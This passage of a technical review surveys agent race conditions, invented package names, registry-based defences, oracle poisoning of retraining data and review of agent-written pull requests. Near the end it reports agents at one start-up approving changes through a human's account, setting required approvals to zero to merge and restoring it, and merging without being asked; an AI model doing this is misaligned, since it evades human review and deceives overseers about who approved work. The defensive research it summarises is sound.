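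Whether a fused tool prevents this depends on what it compares:

| Tool | Colleague raises the limit to 100 | Colleague only corrects a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tools for reading and loading | Loads the wrong limit | Loads the file |
| Fused tool that reads again and loads, comparing nothing | Loads the wrong limit | Loads the file |
| Fused tool that compares the file's hash with the one the agent read | Refuses | Refuses, although the change is harmless |
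| Fused tool that checks that the limit is at most 10 | Refuses | Loads the file |

Both tools that compare something must read the file into memory once, then check and load that copy. If they check the file and then open it again by name, it can still change in the short time between the two steps.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested these choices in a database, using 16 operations such as restarting a job or deleting an unused file. In one experiment, they forced a change between the check and the write. When the check and the write were separate steps, the write did harm in 45.5 per cent of trials, the same rate as with no check. Five of the 11 test conditions (45.5 per cent) contained a harmful change, so the separate check caught none of them. When a single database statement did both the check and the write, no harmful write got through.

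The separate check did much better when changes arrived at random times. It let harmful writes through in at most 0.2 per cent of attempts, whereas unchecked writes did harm in 66 per cent of attempts in one busy setting. A separate check late in the task therefore protects well against accidents, but it fails whenever a change happens between the check and the write.

Zheng and colleagues also compared checking for any new version with checking a stated condition. The version check blocked 80 per cent of harmless changes, while the condition check blocked none. But the condition check missed all five dangers that its conditions did not cover, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it, and the version check caught three of them.

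The rate of harmful writes also depended on whether the model or the surrounding software kept track of the version. When the model had to repeat the version number it had seen, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to a harmful write, mostly because one small model wrote a different number in 43.7 per cent of its proposals. When the software recorded the number, there were none. In the configuration example, the software that runs the agent should therefore record the file's hash. Web servers and other systems already have suitable mechanisms, such as the `If-Match` header, which makes a web request conditional on the version.

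A refusal helps only if the agent reacts sensibly. When no retry was safe, agents still retried 48.2 per cent of the time if they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy. They retried 1.6 per cent of the time if they were told which condition had failed and were shown the current value. The models were all small and open, so larger models may behave differently.

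### Web pages and the agent's own notes

Web pages change while an agent is deciding where to click, and they offer no tool that clicks only if the page is unchanged. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a news site where an advertisement appears shortly after the page loads and covers part of the link the agent has chosen. The agent clicks the same spot and opens the advertisement.

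All ten open-source agents tested made mistakes of this general kind. The three that select items through the page's code instead of by screen position coped with shifts in layout. They still failed when a price changed, because pressing the same button now meant paying more.

A warning in the prompt brought no measurable improvement. Jiang and colleagues then made one agent check for changes to the page immediately before each action, and the number of test cases in which it failed fell from 14 to none. This cut the time between check and action from about ten seconds, which the agent had spent planning, to about 0.13 seconds. The check also stops the agent after many harmless changes, which could be a nuisance on pages with rotating advertisements. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers should accept an action together with a condition and carry out the action only if the condition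 still holds.

An agent's record of earlier tool results can also go out of date. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50, but the agent still says that an order of 60 doesn't qualify. For 40 test questions, the researchers altered a document before the agent read it and restored it right afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 correctly without help and 26 when it received an alert that the file had changed. It answered all 40 correctly when the researchers' system, Concord, repaired or removed the outdated passage in the agent's record.

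Concord does not correct plans or summaries that the agent has already made from the old text. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) confirmed in 30 model-generated workflows that an agent can have the current requirement and still carry out a plan based on an earlier one.

### Several agents sharing files and servers

Agents that work in parallel can cause these changes for one another. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a case on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs software in containers. A faulty update had put a bad container image on three services, and one agent had to repair them. A second agent had to prepare a trial copy of one of the services for the next release. It read the service's image after 4.5 seconds and created the copy after 6.1 seconds. The first agent had listed the services before the copy existed, so it repaired only the three originals,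 after 8.2 seconds, and the copy still had the bad image.

Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the bad image. The mistake came from a gap of a few seconds, and it would stay hidden and cause no trouble until the next release, when the copy would start receiving traffic. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the copy would have had the repaired image.

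Lyu and colleagues built ten pairs of tasks that conflict in this way. Agents without coordination produced a correct result in only 13 per cent of trials. Locks raised the success rate sharply but removed almost all the time saved by working in parallel. Agents read widely when they start and hold their locks while they think, so two agents often wait for each other. Making an agent start again after a conflict was slower than running the agents in sequence and used 83 per cent more tokens.

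CoAgent instead notifies an agent when something it read has changed, and the agent repairs only the affected steps. This approach was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in sequence. In five of 100 trials, an agent misjudged whether a notice mattered to its task.

STORM, a system for coding agents in a shared folder, has a stricter rule. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, give every file a version number, v. STORM accepts an agent's edit only if

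v(g, now) = v(g, when read)

for every file g that the agent has read. Otherwise it rejects the edit and returns the current text. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STORM passed an average of 82.5 per cent of each project's tests, compared with 63.8 per cent when agents worked in separate copies and merged them afterwards. With the other two models, however, a single agent scored higher than STORM on this measure. Even good coordination doesn't always make up for the cost of dividing the work.

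### Transactions for tool calls

A database *transaction* is a group of steps that either all take effect or all fail. This is harder to guarantee with agents' tools, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) divides actions by whether software can undo them. When an agent books a holiday, the system makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, perhaps for a fee. It holds the confirmation email until every step has succeeded and no earlier conflicting work is unfinished.

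In 500 trials where an email should not have gone out, Atomix sent none, while an agent without transactions sent all 500. In a test that deliberately put email in the wrong category, Atomix sent 300. The protection therefore depends on someone describing each tool correctly.

The same study shows why locking each tool call separately isn't enough. When four agents changed the same orders, there were 4.9 conflicts per run with these locks and 5.0 without any, because each agent released its lock before it began to plan. Locking the whole task prevented the conflicts but made the other agents wait.

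*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays more of the work by keeping local changes in a provisional copy and outgoing messages in a queue until it has checked the task as a whole. Neither system can make several irreversible actions succeed or fail together. For example, if the first of two emails goes out and the second fails, the first recipient still has the message.

### Gaps of seconds and gaps of months

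Shortening the gap between check and use helps only when the gap is already short. If a file changes at random about once an hour, the chance of a change within 1.70 seconds is about 0.05 per cent, and fusing the tools reduces it to about 0.002 per cent. If the gap is six months, a change is almost certain, and shortening the gap by two seconds makes no difference.

| Remedy | Gap of seconds or minutes | Gap of weeks or months |
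|---|---|---|
| Lock | Works if everyone who writes to the resource respects it | Unavailable for a stranger's package or domain; a private copy is the closest substitute |
| Fused check and use | Closes the gap if the operation is indivisible | Works for checks that software can run at installation, but not for a person's review |
| Stated condition | Allows harmless changes | Hard to write, since no simple test shows that new code is safe |
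| Notice of a change | The agent can repair its plan | The agent has finished, so somebody else must receive the notice |
| Undoing the action | Often possible | Rarely enough, since others may have built on the result or stolen passwords |
| Content hash | Detects any change | Detects any change |

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes a lock that delays the withdrawal of a permission until the agent has finished writing. That is reasonable for a second, but a lock that lasted a year would be undesirable even where it was possible, because nobody could withdraw the permission during that time.

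A content hash can detect changes over seconds or months because nobody has to prevent changes in the meantime. Concord uses one to detect an edit made seconds ago, and a lockfile uses one to reject a file that somebody replaced months ago. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes tying the approval of an agent's tools to a hash in the same way. A mismatch within a task is easy to handle, since the agent usually just reads the file again. After six months, a mismatch is most likely a legitimate update, but somebody has to review the new code before using it.

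Checking again without a recorded hash or condition is also more reliable after a short gap than after a long one. A browser agent that rechecks the page just before clicking has better information than it had ten seconds earlier, but a second lookup of an invented package name is misleading once a stranger has registered that name.

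## Checks made when the artifact is written

Once someone registers a package name that a model invented, looking it up no longer reveals that it was invented. Several research groups have therefore tried to keep such names out of the text from the start. Some restrict what the model can write or ask it to check its own answer. Others retrain the model or inspect the finished code.

### Asking the model to confirm each name

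Li and Gao's *Chain-of-Confirmation* needs only a few extra prompts after the model has written code. The model first lists the packages in the code and the registry each one comes from. For each package, it must then answer "yes" or "no" to whether that exact name exists in that registry. Finally, it is given the original task again, with an instruction to use only the packages it has confirmed, and writes a new version of the code.

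Li and Gao tested this on GPT-4o mini with 20,721 programming questions, and compared it with two simple instructions.

| Prompt | Packages named | Invented | Invented share | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1,925 | 146 | 7.48% | 1,779 |
| "Don't recommend packages that can't be fetched" | 1,398 | 90 | 6.43% | 1,308 |
| "Avoid recommending packages" | 809 | 46 | 5.68% | 763 |
| Chain-of-Confirmation | 1,569 | 57 | 3.63% | 1,512 |

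(The first share should be 7.58 per cent, going by the counts.) The simple instructions mostly made the model name fewer packages of every kind. The second instruction removed 100 invented names and 1,016 real ones, while Chain-of-Confirmation removed 89 invented names and 267 real ones. Losing a real package does no harm if the code works without it, but a drop of more than half suggests that many useful packages were lost too.

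The method relies on models being more accurate when asked separately about a name than when they first write it. This fits the 2024 finding that most models could usually tell whether a package name was valid, even one they had invented. But the method never checks a registry. The model answers from its training data, so its answer can't reflect packages published or removed later, and it may confidently confirm a false name.

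The improvement may also depend on the model. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method in which small open models check and rewrite their own answers. The share of invented packages fell from 6.27 to 3.98 per cent for CodeLlama, which also named only half as many packages. It fell only from 8.39 to 7.55 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder.

Li and Gao consider prompts a limited defence and also propose a program that sits between the model and the developer. It would look up each package, address and build plugin in the live registries and show warnings beside the code. They did not measure how many bad references this would stop.

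### Restricting what the model can write

PackMonitor intervenes while the model is writing. At each step, the model gives every token (a short piece of a word) in its vocabulary a score, and the software that runs it picks the next token according to the scores. When PackMonitor detects a `pip install` command in a code block, it compares the possible tokens with a list of 706,618 PyPI names. Write s for the part of the name written so far and v for a possible next token. The new score is

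score′(v) = score(v) if some name on the list begins with s + v, and −∞ otherwise.

A score of minus infinity gives the token a probability of zero. Suppose the list contained only `requests` and `requests-oauthlib`. After `requests`, the model could end the name or add a hyphen. After the hyphen, it could write only `oauthlib`.

Liu and colleagues tested five open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Without PackMonitor, the models invented 3.25 to 8.39 per cent of the packages they recommended. PackMonitor reduced this to zero, but the models took 7 to 28 per cent longer to answer. Putting a selection of valid names in the prompt worked much less well, and for one model the share of invented packages rose slightly.

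The zero follows from PackMonitor's design, since a name that isn't on the list can't appear in the command. If PackMonitor blocks the end of an invented name, the model has to finish with a real name that starts the same way, which may belong to an unrelated package. Liu and colleagues measured whether the names existed, but not whether the packages suited the task. A wrong but real package installs without the error that an unregistered name would cause.

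The models' scores on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, did not change. This is weak evidence that PackMonitor is harmless, because those problems require only a single function and rarely an install command, so it would hardly ever have intervened.

PackMonitor also covers only `pip install` commands in chat answers, not requirements files, container files or build configuration. Nobody has tested it in a coding agent. Only whoever runs the model can change its scores, so a customer of a commercial model would need the provider to add PackMonitor.

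### Retraining the model

Further training on examples without invented names can reduce how often a model invents them, but it may make the model worse at coding. According to Liu and colleagues, such training cut the share of invented names in DeepSeek-Coder's output from 16.14 to 2.66 per cent, but the share of HumanEval problems the model solved fell from 72.6 to 45.7 per cent.

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, try to avoid this damage with *adaptive unlearning*. The model first writes code for a task and lists the packages the code needs. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's index and marks every token of the list as part of a real name, part of an invented name, or neither. Training then adjusts the model to reduce

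L = 1.00 × L(real) + 1.25 × L(invented) + 1.00 × L(rest).

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to write the real names, and the second as it becomes less likely to write the invented ones. The third limits changes in how the model writes the rest of the text. In an early version without this third term, the model lost much of its coding ability and sometimes didn't stop writing.

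The model trains on the same answers several times and then writes new ones. When a task stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords the task and continues, to avoid memorising the right answer to one prompt.

For a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model, the share of invented names fell from 21.23 to 2.56 per cent, and the average score on four coding tests rose from 67.0 to 68.6. For a 16-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 27.75 to 6.13 per cent, but the coding score dropped from 77.4 to 73.2. On the smaller model, only rewarding real names or only suppressing invented ones left the share at about 12 per cent, so both parts contributed to the full reduction.

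The starting rates are high because Spracklen and colleagues chose 20 tasks that provoke inventions. The 40 test prompts were new to the model, but they reworded those same 20 tasks, with two prompts per task. The results are therefore good evidence that the improvement holds when a task is reworded, but weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes BOUND, a method that finds the parts of a model that most affect its choice between real and invented package names and adds a small set of extra weights there. The share of invented names fell by 79.9 per cent on the prompts used for the edit and by 65.4 per cent on new prompts that also asked for package recommendations, but by only 12.8 per cent when the models wrote code.

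### Scoring a name by its registry record

To catch invented names that somebody has already registered, two detectors also examine the package's record on PyPI.

*Names Can Hurt* describes a detector that takes the package names from finished code and looks each one up. It treats a missing name as invented, unless a table of 24 import names links it to a real package. If the name exists, a classifier trained on labelled examples scores it on ten features, including its similarity to popular names, its number of maintainers and whether its record links to GitHub. If any name fails, the model tries again, and if a name still fails, a larger model takes over.

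The test used Llama 3.1 8B and 300 prompts, about a third of them written to get the model to invent package names. The first answer passed the detector in 62 per cent of cases, and later attempts raised this to 76 per cent. For the other 72 prompts, the user would get a warning not to install the packages. The larger model fixed only 14 of the 85 cases it received, apparently because it was also a Llama model and invented many of the same names.

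The number of maintainers and the GitHub link supplied 82 per cent of the classifier's information, and a hand-written rule based on these two features did just as well. But PyPI's public interface usually leaves out the maintainers, and an attacker can easily add a GitHub link. The study did not test the classifier against packages disguised with an added link.

Hillah and colleagues' detector produces a probability instead of a yes or no. A missing name gets about 0.98. An existing package gets a score only if somebody registered it in the previous 180 days: 0.40 if it has a single release, 0.30 if the author field is empty, and 0.25 if the description is missing or only one word long. If several rules apply, the detector uses the highest score. Reviewers' verdicts then adjust the scores. After s correct warnings and f false alarms, the score for an empty author field becomes

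(3 + s) / (10 + s + f),

which falls to 0.27 after one false alarm and 0.10 after twenty. A team could, for example, review anything above 0.20 and block anything above 0.90.

The researchers chose the starting scores for existing packages using their judgement, so a score of 0.30 doesn't mean that three in ten such packages are malicious. In a test on 1,734 pieces of code from six models, these rules added ten warnings, all about two recent packages that the prompts had named. Hillah and colleagues did not judge either package to be malicious. The test shows that the rules can flag packages that a lookup passes, but it can't show how many of these are dangerous.

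### The right name and the right package

The Python package tabula-py extracts tables from PDF files, and programs load it with the line `import tabula`. Because the package and import names differ, a model can easily write `pip install tabula` by mistake, which names a different package on PyPI. tabula-py's *FAQ* warns that the two packages conflict and tells users to remove `tabula` before they install `tabula-py`.

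Checking that the package exists doesn't reveal this mistake. In Chain-of-Confirmation, the correct answer to whether `tabula` is on PyPI is "yes", so the name stays. PackMonitor allows any name on its list. Adaptive unlearning would label `tabula` as real and train the model to write it more often. Hillah and colleagues' rules ignore any package older than 180 days.

The classifier in *Names Can Hurt* flagged `tabula` with a score of 0.57, on a scale where 1 means certainly fake. But it also gave 0.56 to a Mozilla project, so the score doesn't separate wrong packages from right ones. The detector's table of import names doesn't help either, because the detector checks it only after a lookup fails. This order is deliberate, because if the detector accepted an import name that the table linked to a trusted package, an attacker could register that name and benefit from the trust. It would be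 safer to correct the command to `pip install tabula-py`.

In this case the user's program stops with an error, and a search leads to the FAQ. An attacker who owned such a name could include a working copy of the expected tool, so the user would notice nothing.

A lookup establishes only that c(r, t) ≠ ∅. The user also needs the content to come from the project they have in mind, and neither the name nor the list shows whether it does. This problem appears in Spracklen and colleagues' illustration of adaptive unlearning, where training makes two invented names less likely and two real ones, `uvicorn` and `wsgiref`, almost certain. But `wsgiref` comes with Python, so nobody needs to install it. The check counted it as a success because PyPI also has a package with that name.

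### Oracle poisoning

In machine learning, an *oracle* is the source of correct labels. Adaptive unlearning uses the package registry as its oracle, and anybody can add a name to the registry. Spracklen and colleagues call the resulting attack *oracle poisoning*.

Suppose a model often invents a certain name. If the developers retrain the model while nobody owns the name, the lookup fails and training makes the name less likely. But if an attacker registers the name first, the lookup succeeds and the same training makes it more likely. The process gives no sign that anything is wrong. The method also reinforces the real names that the model already tends to write, so a frequently invented name, the most useful kind to an attacker, would be reinforced a good deal once registered.

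Churilov points out that the first step of such an attack is rare. At the measured rate of about 1 per cent in six months, developers who retrained a model with a fresh copy of the registry at the end of that period would mislabel about one in a hundred of the invented names, plus any that somebody had registered earlier.

Labels can be wrong even without an attacker. npm's security placeholders are themselves packages, so a plain lookup succeeds for a name that npm has blocked because of malware. Churilov put the placeholders in a separate category. A developer who didn't could train a model to recommend names that once carried malware. Those recommendations would be harmless as long as npm kept the placeholders.

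Mistakes are easier to correct in a list than in a trained model. PackMonitor's developers can delete a bad name from the list and rebuild the search structure for 700,000 names in about four seconds, whereas a model that has learned the name needs more training. Spracklen and colleagues sensibly recommend auditing the copy of the registry for planted names before training, but the auditor has to distinguish malicious registrations from legitimate ones, which the two detectors can't do reliably.

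### How a list of valid names ages

PackMonitor's list has 706,618 names, and by November 2026 PyPI had about 857,000, so the list would exclude at least 150,000 current names. Many of these belong to legitimate new projects, and a model that can't write the right name may write an older, wrong one instead. The classifier in *Names Can Hurt* has a similar weakness, since a new package may have no GitHub link on record and may not resemble any name on the detector's list of popular names. The study warns that the classifier could flag such packages for months.

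But an old list also blocks every invented name that an attacker has registered since it was compiled. It works rather like a waiting period for new packages that ends at the next update. Liu and colleagues recommend regular updates to keep the list accurate. Each update admits both legitimate new packages and attackers' packages, so updating more often blocks fewer legitimate packages but lets in more malicious ones.

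An old list also includes the names of packages that have since been removed. At the removal rate JFrog found for PyPI, 309 packages a month, a nine-month-old list would contain about 2,800 such names. Updating the list deletes a removed package's name only if nobody has registered it again. If a stranger has, the name appears on both the old and new lists, so comparing them doesn't reveal the change.

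A name can also stay on a list of valid names while control of it becomes doubtful, and a check against the list would pass whoever controlled the name. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, bases many publishers' names on web domains, which can lapse. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examined 4,053 of these names that had remained valid after their domains lapsed. Publishers released new versions under 547 of them after the lapse, and under 214 after somebody had registered the domain again. The original developers may have published all of these versions, but finding out would require comparing the packages' signing keys and contents.

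### What these checks can tell about later changes

An invented name that never enters the text can't become dangerous later. In the earlier example, there was a 42 per cent chance that somebody would register at least one of 50 invented names within six months. If adaptive unlearning removed 88 per cent of them, as it did in the test on the smaller model, six would remain and the chance would fall to about 6 per cent (1 − 0.989⁶). PackMonitor would remove all the invented names in the commands it covers, and Chain-of-Confirmation would remove perhaps half.

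The same text would also contain about a thousand names of real packages, and those packages can change later. Chain-of-Confirmation, PackMonitor, adaptive unlearning and BOUND do not cover such changes, because they deal only with whether a name is valid when the model writes it or when developers train the model.

The detectors provide a little more, because a package's age and author are clues to a recent change, and a team can repeat the check later, as Hillah and colleagues advise doing periodically. In the example with five dates, a stranger registered a package on 20 March. Suppose that package has only one release and a team checks it with Hillah and colleagues' detector. On 14 May the package is 55 days old and scores 0.40, which is enough to trigger a review but not a block. After mid-September it is more than 180 days old, and a team that first runs the detector in October gets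 no warning.

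## Checks at the time of use and after approval

Real packages, domains and repositories can pass every check when the text is written and change afterwards, so a reviewer has to decide what an approval can guarantee. On GitHub, a person or an agent proposes an edit as a *pull request*, and a reviewer approves it before somebody *merges* it into the project's shared code. GitHub records which account approved which version of the text, and when, but not what the packages and addresses in that text delivered at the time.

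### What an approval covers

A commit hash fixes the text, and so the reference r, but c(r, t) can still change. A reviewer who wants an approval to hold later must also record the content. Write H(x) for the content hash of x. Suppose the reviewer records h = H(c(r, t₀)) and lets the approval run for d days. At time t₁ the approval holds only if

H(c(r, t₁)) = h and t₁ ≤ t₀ + d.

The hash detects new content, and the deadline covers content that has stayed the same while knowledge about it has changed, for example because somebody has published a flaw in it. An unregistered name has no content to hash, so the reviewer should reject it rather than approve it for a limited time.

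Published advice covers parts of this. OpenSSF (2025) suggests instructing coding assistants to use content hashes for container images, commit hashes for GitHub Actions plugins and integrity checks for outside scripts, but it accepts a version range for packages. It also suggests telling assistants not to add invented packages, which probably achieves little, since a similar instruction hardly helped in Li and Gao's test. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports that a draft of SLSA, a framework of security requirements for software supply chains, calls for two trusted people to agree to each change to protected code. Two people are harder to fool than one, but both can approve a package that later becomes malicious.

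Manji, the technical lead of a London start-up with three engineers, studied 786 pull requests merged there between July and October 2026. Agents were involved in at least 84 per cent of them. From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main code that did not come from an automatic update service had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of these, an agent had submitted the only such approval, using Manji's account. Neither GitHub's records nor the agents' logs show whether Manji or the agent decided to approve them. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from people on a list.

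GitHub recorded two other approvals "with one precondition" as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix the engineer had asked for. A reviewer who writes "fine once the package is pinned" has therefore approved the unpinned package. Requesting changes is safer because it blocks the merge.

### Checking again before installation or deployment

For those 263 merges at Manji's company, the required tests finished a median of one minute before the merge. But the company released to production only five times in twelve weeks, so an approved change could wait days or weeks before anyone used it. Repeating the check at deployment shortens the time between check and use, and a lockfile with hashes does this automatically for packages.

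An *install gate* is a program that intercepts an install command and blocks it unless it meets set rules. The rules often include an *allowlist*, a list of already approved packages. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released guidance, published on the Australian government's site as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to TechInformed, the guidance recommends trusted registries, approved lists of tools, readable logs of tool use and an inventory of components. Berkeley Lab tells its staff to confirm before installing a package that it exists, matches the intended project and has plausible maintainers and download history. It also tells them to review an agent's lockfile changes like any other code.

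A gate for coding agents could combine these rules by installing a package immediately if the lockfile contains its hash, applying a waiting period to new releases of packages on the allowlist, and requiring a person's approval for any other package. The waiting period conflicts with OpenSSF's sample instructions, which tell assistants to prefer the latest stable release.

It is uncertain how many pull requests the gate would interrupt. It would stop about 1.3 per cent of those written by agents if *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* is right about how many add a package. But that study counted 2,128 added packages, whereas Singla and colleagues' figures imply about 24,000 in 33,596 pull requests, so the two studies evidently count differently. The 2,128 additions involved 1,119 different packages, so a short allowlist would block many ordinary requests.

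There seems to be no published test of whether an allowlist or install gate keeps agents from installing malicious packages. The closest is the work of Sharma and colleagues, who used a tool called YUL to correct nearly all the old versions that agents wrote. Agents can evidently work with a gate that refuses their first choice.

An allowlist of names alone will still accept a package after a stranger takes it over, so each entry also needs a hash or a record of the owner. A gate also fails if the agent can switch it off. At Manji's company, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Another agent, instructed only to do research, merged two pull requests. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that an attacker's review comment can instruct an agent to weaken security controls. Changing the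 gate's settings should therefore require a password that no agent has.

A gate that stops for a person's decision also won't help if the developer has told the agent not to ask. *Developers' AI agents pose rising software supply risks* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the security company UpGuard examined more than 18,000 agent configuration files on GitHub and found that about one in five developers had allowed high-risk actions without human oversight.

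### Expiry dates and rescans

CISA advises assessing open-source software before adoption, monitoring it for as long as it is in use and keeping an inventory, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). In its sample instructions, OpenSSF asks the assistant to note any component that may need a later audit. A team still has to decide how often to check the components it uses.

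If a team scans every T days and a target changes at a random moment, the change goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average. In a project that builds four times a day, about 60 builds would run before a monthly scan found the change, 14 before a weekly scan and two before a daily scan. A gate that compares hashes at every installation has no such delay. Rescans therefore matter most for text that no gate protects, such as setup guides, skill files and old scripts.

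The lookups take little time. Churilov's checks of 2,464 names, at no more than one request per second to each server, took 81 minutes in one round and 66 in the other. Human review takes more effort. If a company has 2,000 references and each approval lasts 90 days, about 22 expire every day, and reviewers would soon renew them without looking. Software could renew those whose hash and owner are unchanged and for which nobody has published a warning, so people would review only the rest. No published study seems to have tested approvals that expire or compared different approval periods.

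A rescan also needs to be compared with the earlier result. Otherwise, a name that was missing before and that a stranger has since claimed would look like an improvement. Manji describes another misleading result, in which a merge script wrongly recorded four changes as having passed because it read a summary of the test results instead of the one required test.

### Watching for a registration

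A team can instead keep a list of the unregistered names in its files and respond when somebody registers one. Churilov recommends that future studies include such monitoring. Unit 42 already keeps a watchlist of domains and examines the owner and content of each one that is newly registered.

The number of alerts is probably manageable. In Churilov's data, a list of all 2,282 names would have produced about one alert every eight days, so a team with 50 such names would expect roughly one a year. Each alert needs a fast response, because the malicious sites that Unit 42 observed went up within hours of registration. Blocking the name automatically and investigating afterwards is safer than waiting for someone to read the alert.

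Unit 42 removes a domain from its watchlist if it finds the new site harmless. This is a weakness, because an attacker can wait before doing harm, as the new owners did in the JFrog and polyfill.io cases. Unit 42 also notes that attackers show harmless pages to automated visitors. A team should therefore keep watching a name for as long as any of its files contain it. No published comparison shows whether organisations with watchlists suffer fewer attacks.

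### What should prompt a new check

| Reference | Who can change the target | Does a content hash help? | What should trigger a new check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered package | Anyone the registry allows to claim the name | There is nothing to hash, but a rule that requires a hash blocks installation | Registration of the name |
| Lapsed domain | Whoever registers it next | Yes for a fixed script or download, no if the program sends data there | A failed link, an approaching expiry date or a new holder |
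| Renamed account | The holder of the old name, or whoever claims it | Yes, as a full commit hash | A redirect, or a different permanent repository number |
| Moved tag | The maintainer, or an intruder with the same access | Yes, as a full commit hash | The tag points to a different commit |
| Version range | The package's owner, or a thief with the owner's password | Yes, in a lockfile, until somebody refreshes it | A new release, or a published warning |
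| Documentation link | The site's operator, or the domain's next holder | Rarely, since pages change for good reasons and readers don't compare hashes | A redirect, a new domain holder or a changed install command |

Suppose that on 1 June an agent proposes a change that adds PDF reports to a website, and the change contains one reference of each kind. The reviewer replaces the unregistered package with one the project already uses, and adds the unregistered name to a watchlist in case a model has written it elsewhere. The reviewer also replaces the script on the lapsed domain with a copy on the project's own server. Two build plugins, one under a renamed account and one with a movable tag, need changes too, so the reviewer updates the references to use current addresses and full commit hashes. A lockfile records one release from the version range. The setup guide links to a vendor's page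 for the install command, so the reviewer copies the command into the guide with an exact version and keeps the link for background reading.

The approval names the commit, includes the recorded hashes and runs until 1 September.

| Date | Event | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June | The agent adds colleagues' finished work to the proposed change | GitHub cancels the approval; the recorded hashes are the same, so the reviewer soon renews it |
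| 20 June | The company deploys the website | The installer compares the hashes and continues |
| 8 July | Somebody publishes a flaw in the locked release | The hash still matches; a scan for known flaws raises the alarm |
| 2 August | A stranger registers the missing package name | The website is safe, but the alert leads the team to an old script that still contains the name |
| 14 August | The vendor's domain changes hands | A test for broken links passes; only a tool that recorded the holder notices |
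| 1 September | The approval expires | Software renews the unchanged items, and a person reviews the link |

### How well reviewers check

In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners how they review AI-written and human-written pull requests. Of the practitioners, 61.1 per cent said they required more evidence for AI-written ones. If doubts remained, 43.9 per cent would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4 per cent who would block a human-written one.

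Records of actual reviews are less reassuring. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. About 61 per cent had no review, only AI systems had reviewed another 23 per cent, and at least one person had reviewed the remaining 16 per cent. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing similar shares of each, 30 and 31 per cent respectively. But 28 per cent of the human comments on agent-written changes were commands to an agent, and the rest included remarks as brief as "thanks".

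Rahman and colleagues summarise experiments with mixed results on whether labelling AI-written code makes reviewers more careful. In one with 28 students, knowing that a model had written the code led to more checking and better repairs. In another with 385 developers, the label had no clear effect on whether they accepted a revision, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions.

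Extra checks also add to reviewers' existing workload. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8 per cent more rounds of review. At Manji's company, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because somebody had changed the text afterwards. In 29 of these cases, the new commit only brought in finished work from the main code. One engineer said that approving an unchanged edit again took "close to zero effort" and added little. Reviewers may get used to approving again without looking. A tool could request a new dependency review only when a reference or its hash has changed, but nobody seems to have tested this.

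Automated reviewers don't get tired, but they have other faults. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection, but concedes that a model may approve a change without comment when an unsure person would express doubt. It also concedes that a model may miss the kinds of mistake it tends to make itself, and proposes using several different models. This gives less protection against invented package names than it might seem to, because models from different companies invent some of the same names. Looking up each name in the package registry avoids this weakness because the result doesn't depend on a model's output.

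*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) introduces a test set of 89 malicious and 50 harmless pull requests, and argues that an AI reviewer should have to identify the actual flaw in a malicious change as well as reject it. This also matters for references, because an agent given the wrong explanation may fix something else and resubmit the same bad package.

It seems nobody has measured how often people or AI reviewers catch an unsafe reference in an agent-written change. Singla and colleagues counted vulnerable versions in proposed changes, but not how many of them reviewers stopped. Their planned benchmark judges an agent's choice by the warnings that were public on a fixed date, so it wouldn't test whether anyone notices a later change. Two engineers at Manji's company said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the edited text. Two people are very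 little evidence, but checking a reference does require looking outside the edited text, because the package or page it points to isn't there.

### Who should do the checking

TechRadar's *Mitigating the risks of package hallucination and 'slopsquatting'*, an opinion article by a risk manager at Oxylabs, puts most of the responsibility on the organisation that runs the code. It argues that slopsquatting works only if somebody in the organisation runs a model's code without validating it, and that attackers can add their packages to any public list of valid names. TechTarget's *Slopsquatting explained* quotes an expert who wants the fix "at the registry and pipeline layer" because developers have limited attention.

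Both views allow for install gates, because a pipeline, the automated system that builds and deploys software, usually belongs to the organisation that installs the package. The disagreement is over how much registries and model makers should do as well.

A registry can protect all its users without any action on their part, as npm's placeholders already do for names that once carried malware. Blocking the 104 names that all five models invented would also be easy, but it would have prevented only one of the 25 registrations in Churilov's data, and not the one known to have carried malware. Blocking all 2,282 names would have prevented all 25, but it would also have turned away honest developers who wanted those names. Researchers also need somewhere to send such lists. PyPI's security team reviewed Churilov's list, but npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support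 site redirected reports to a rewards programme that did not suit academic research.

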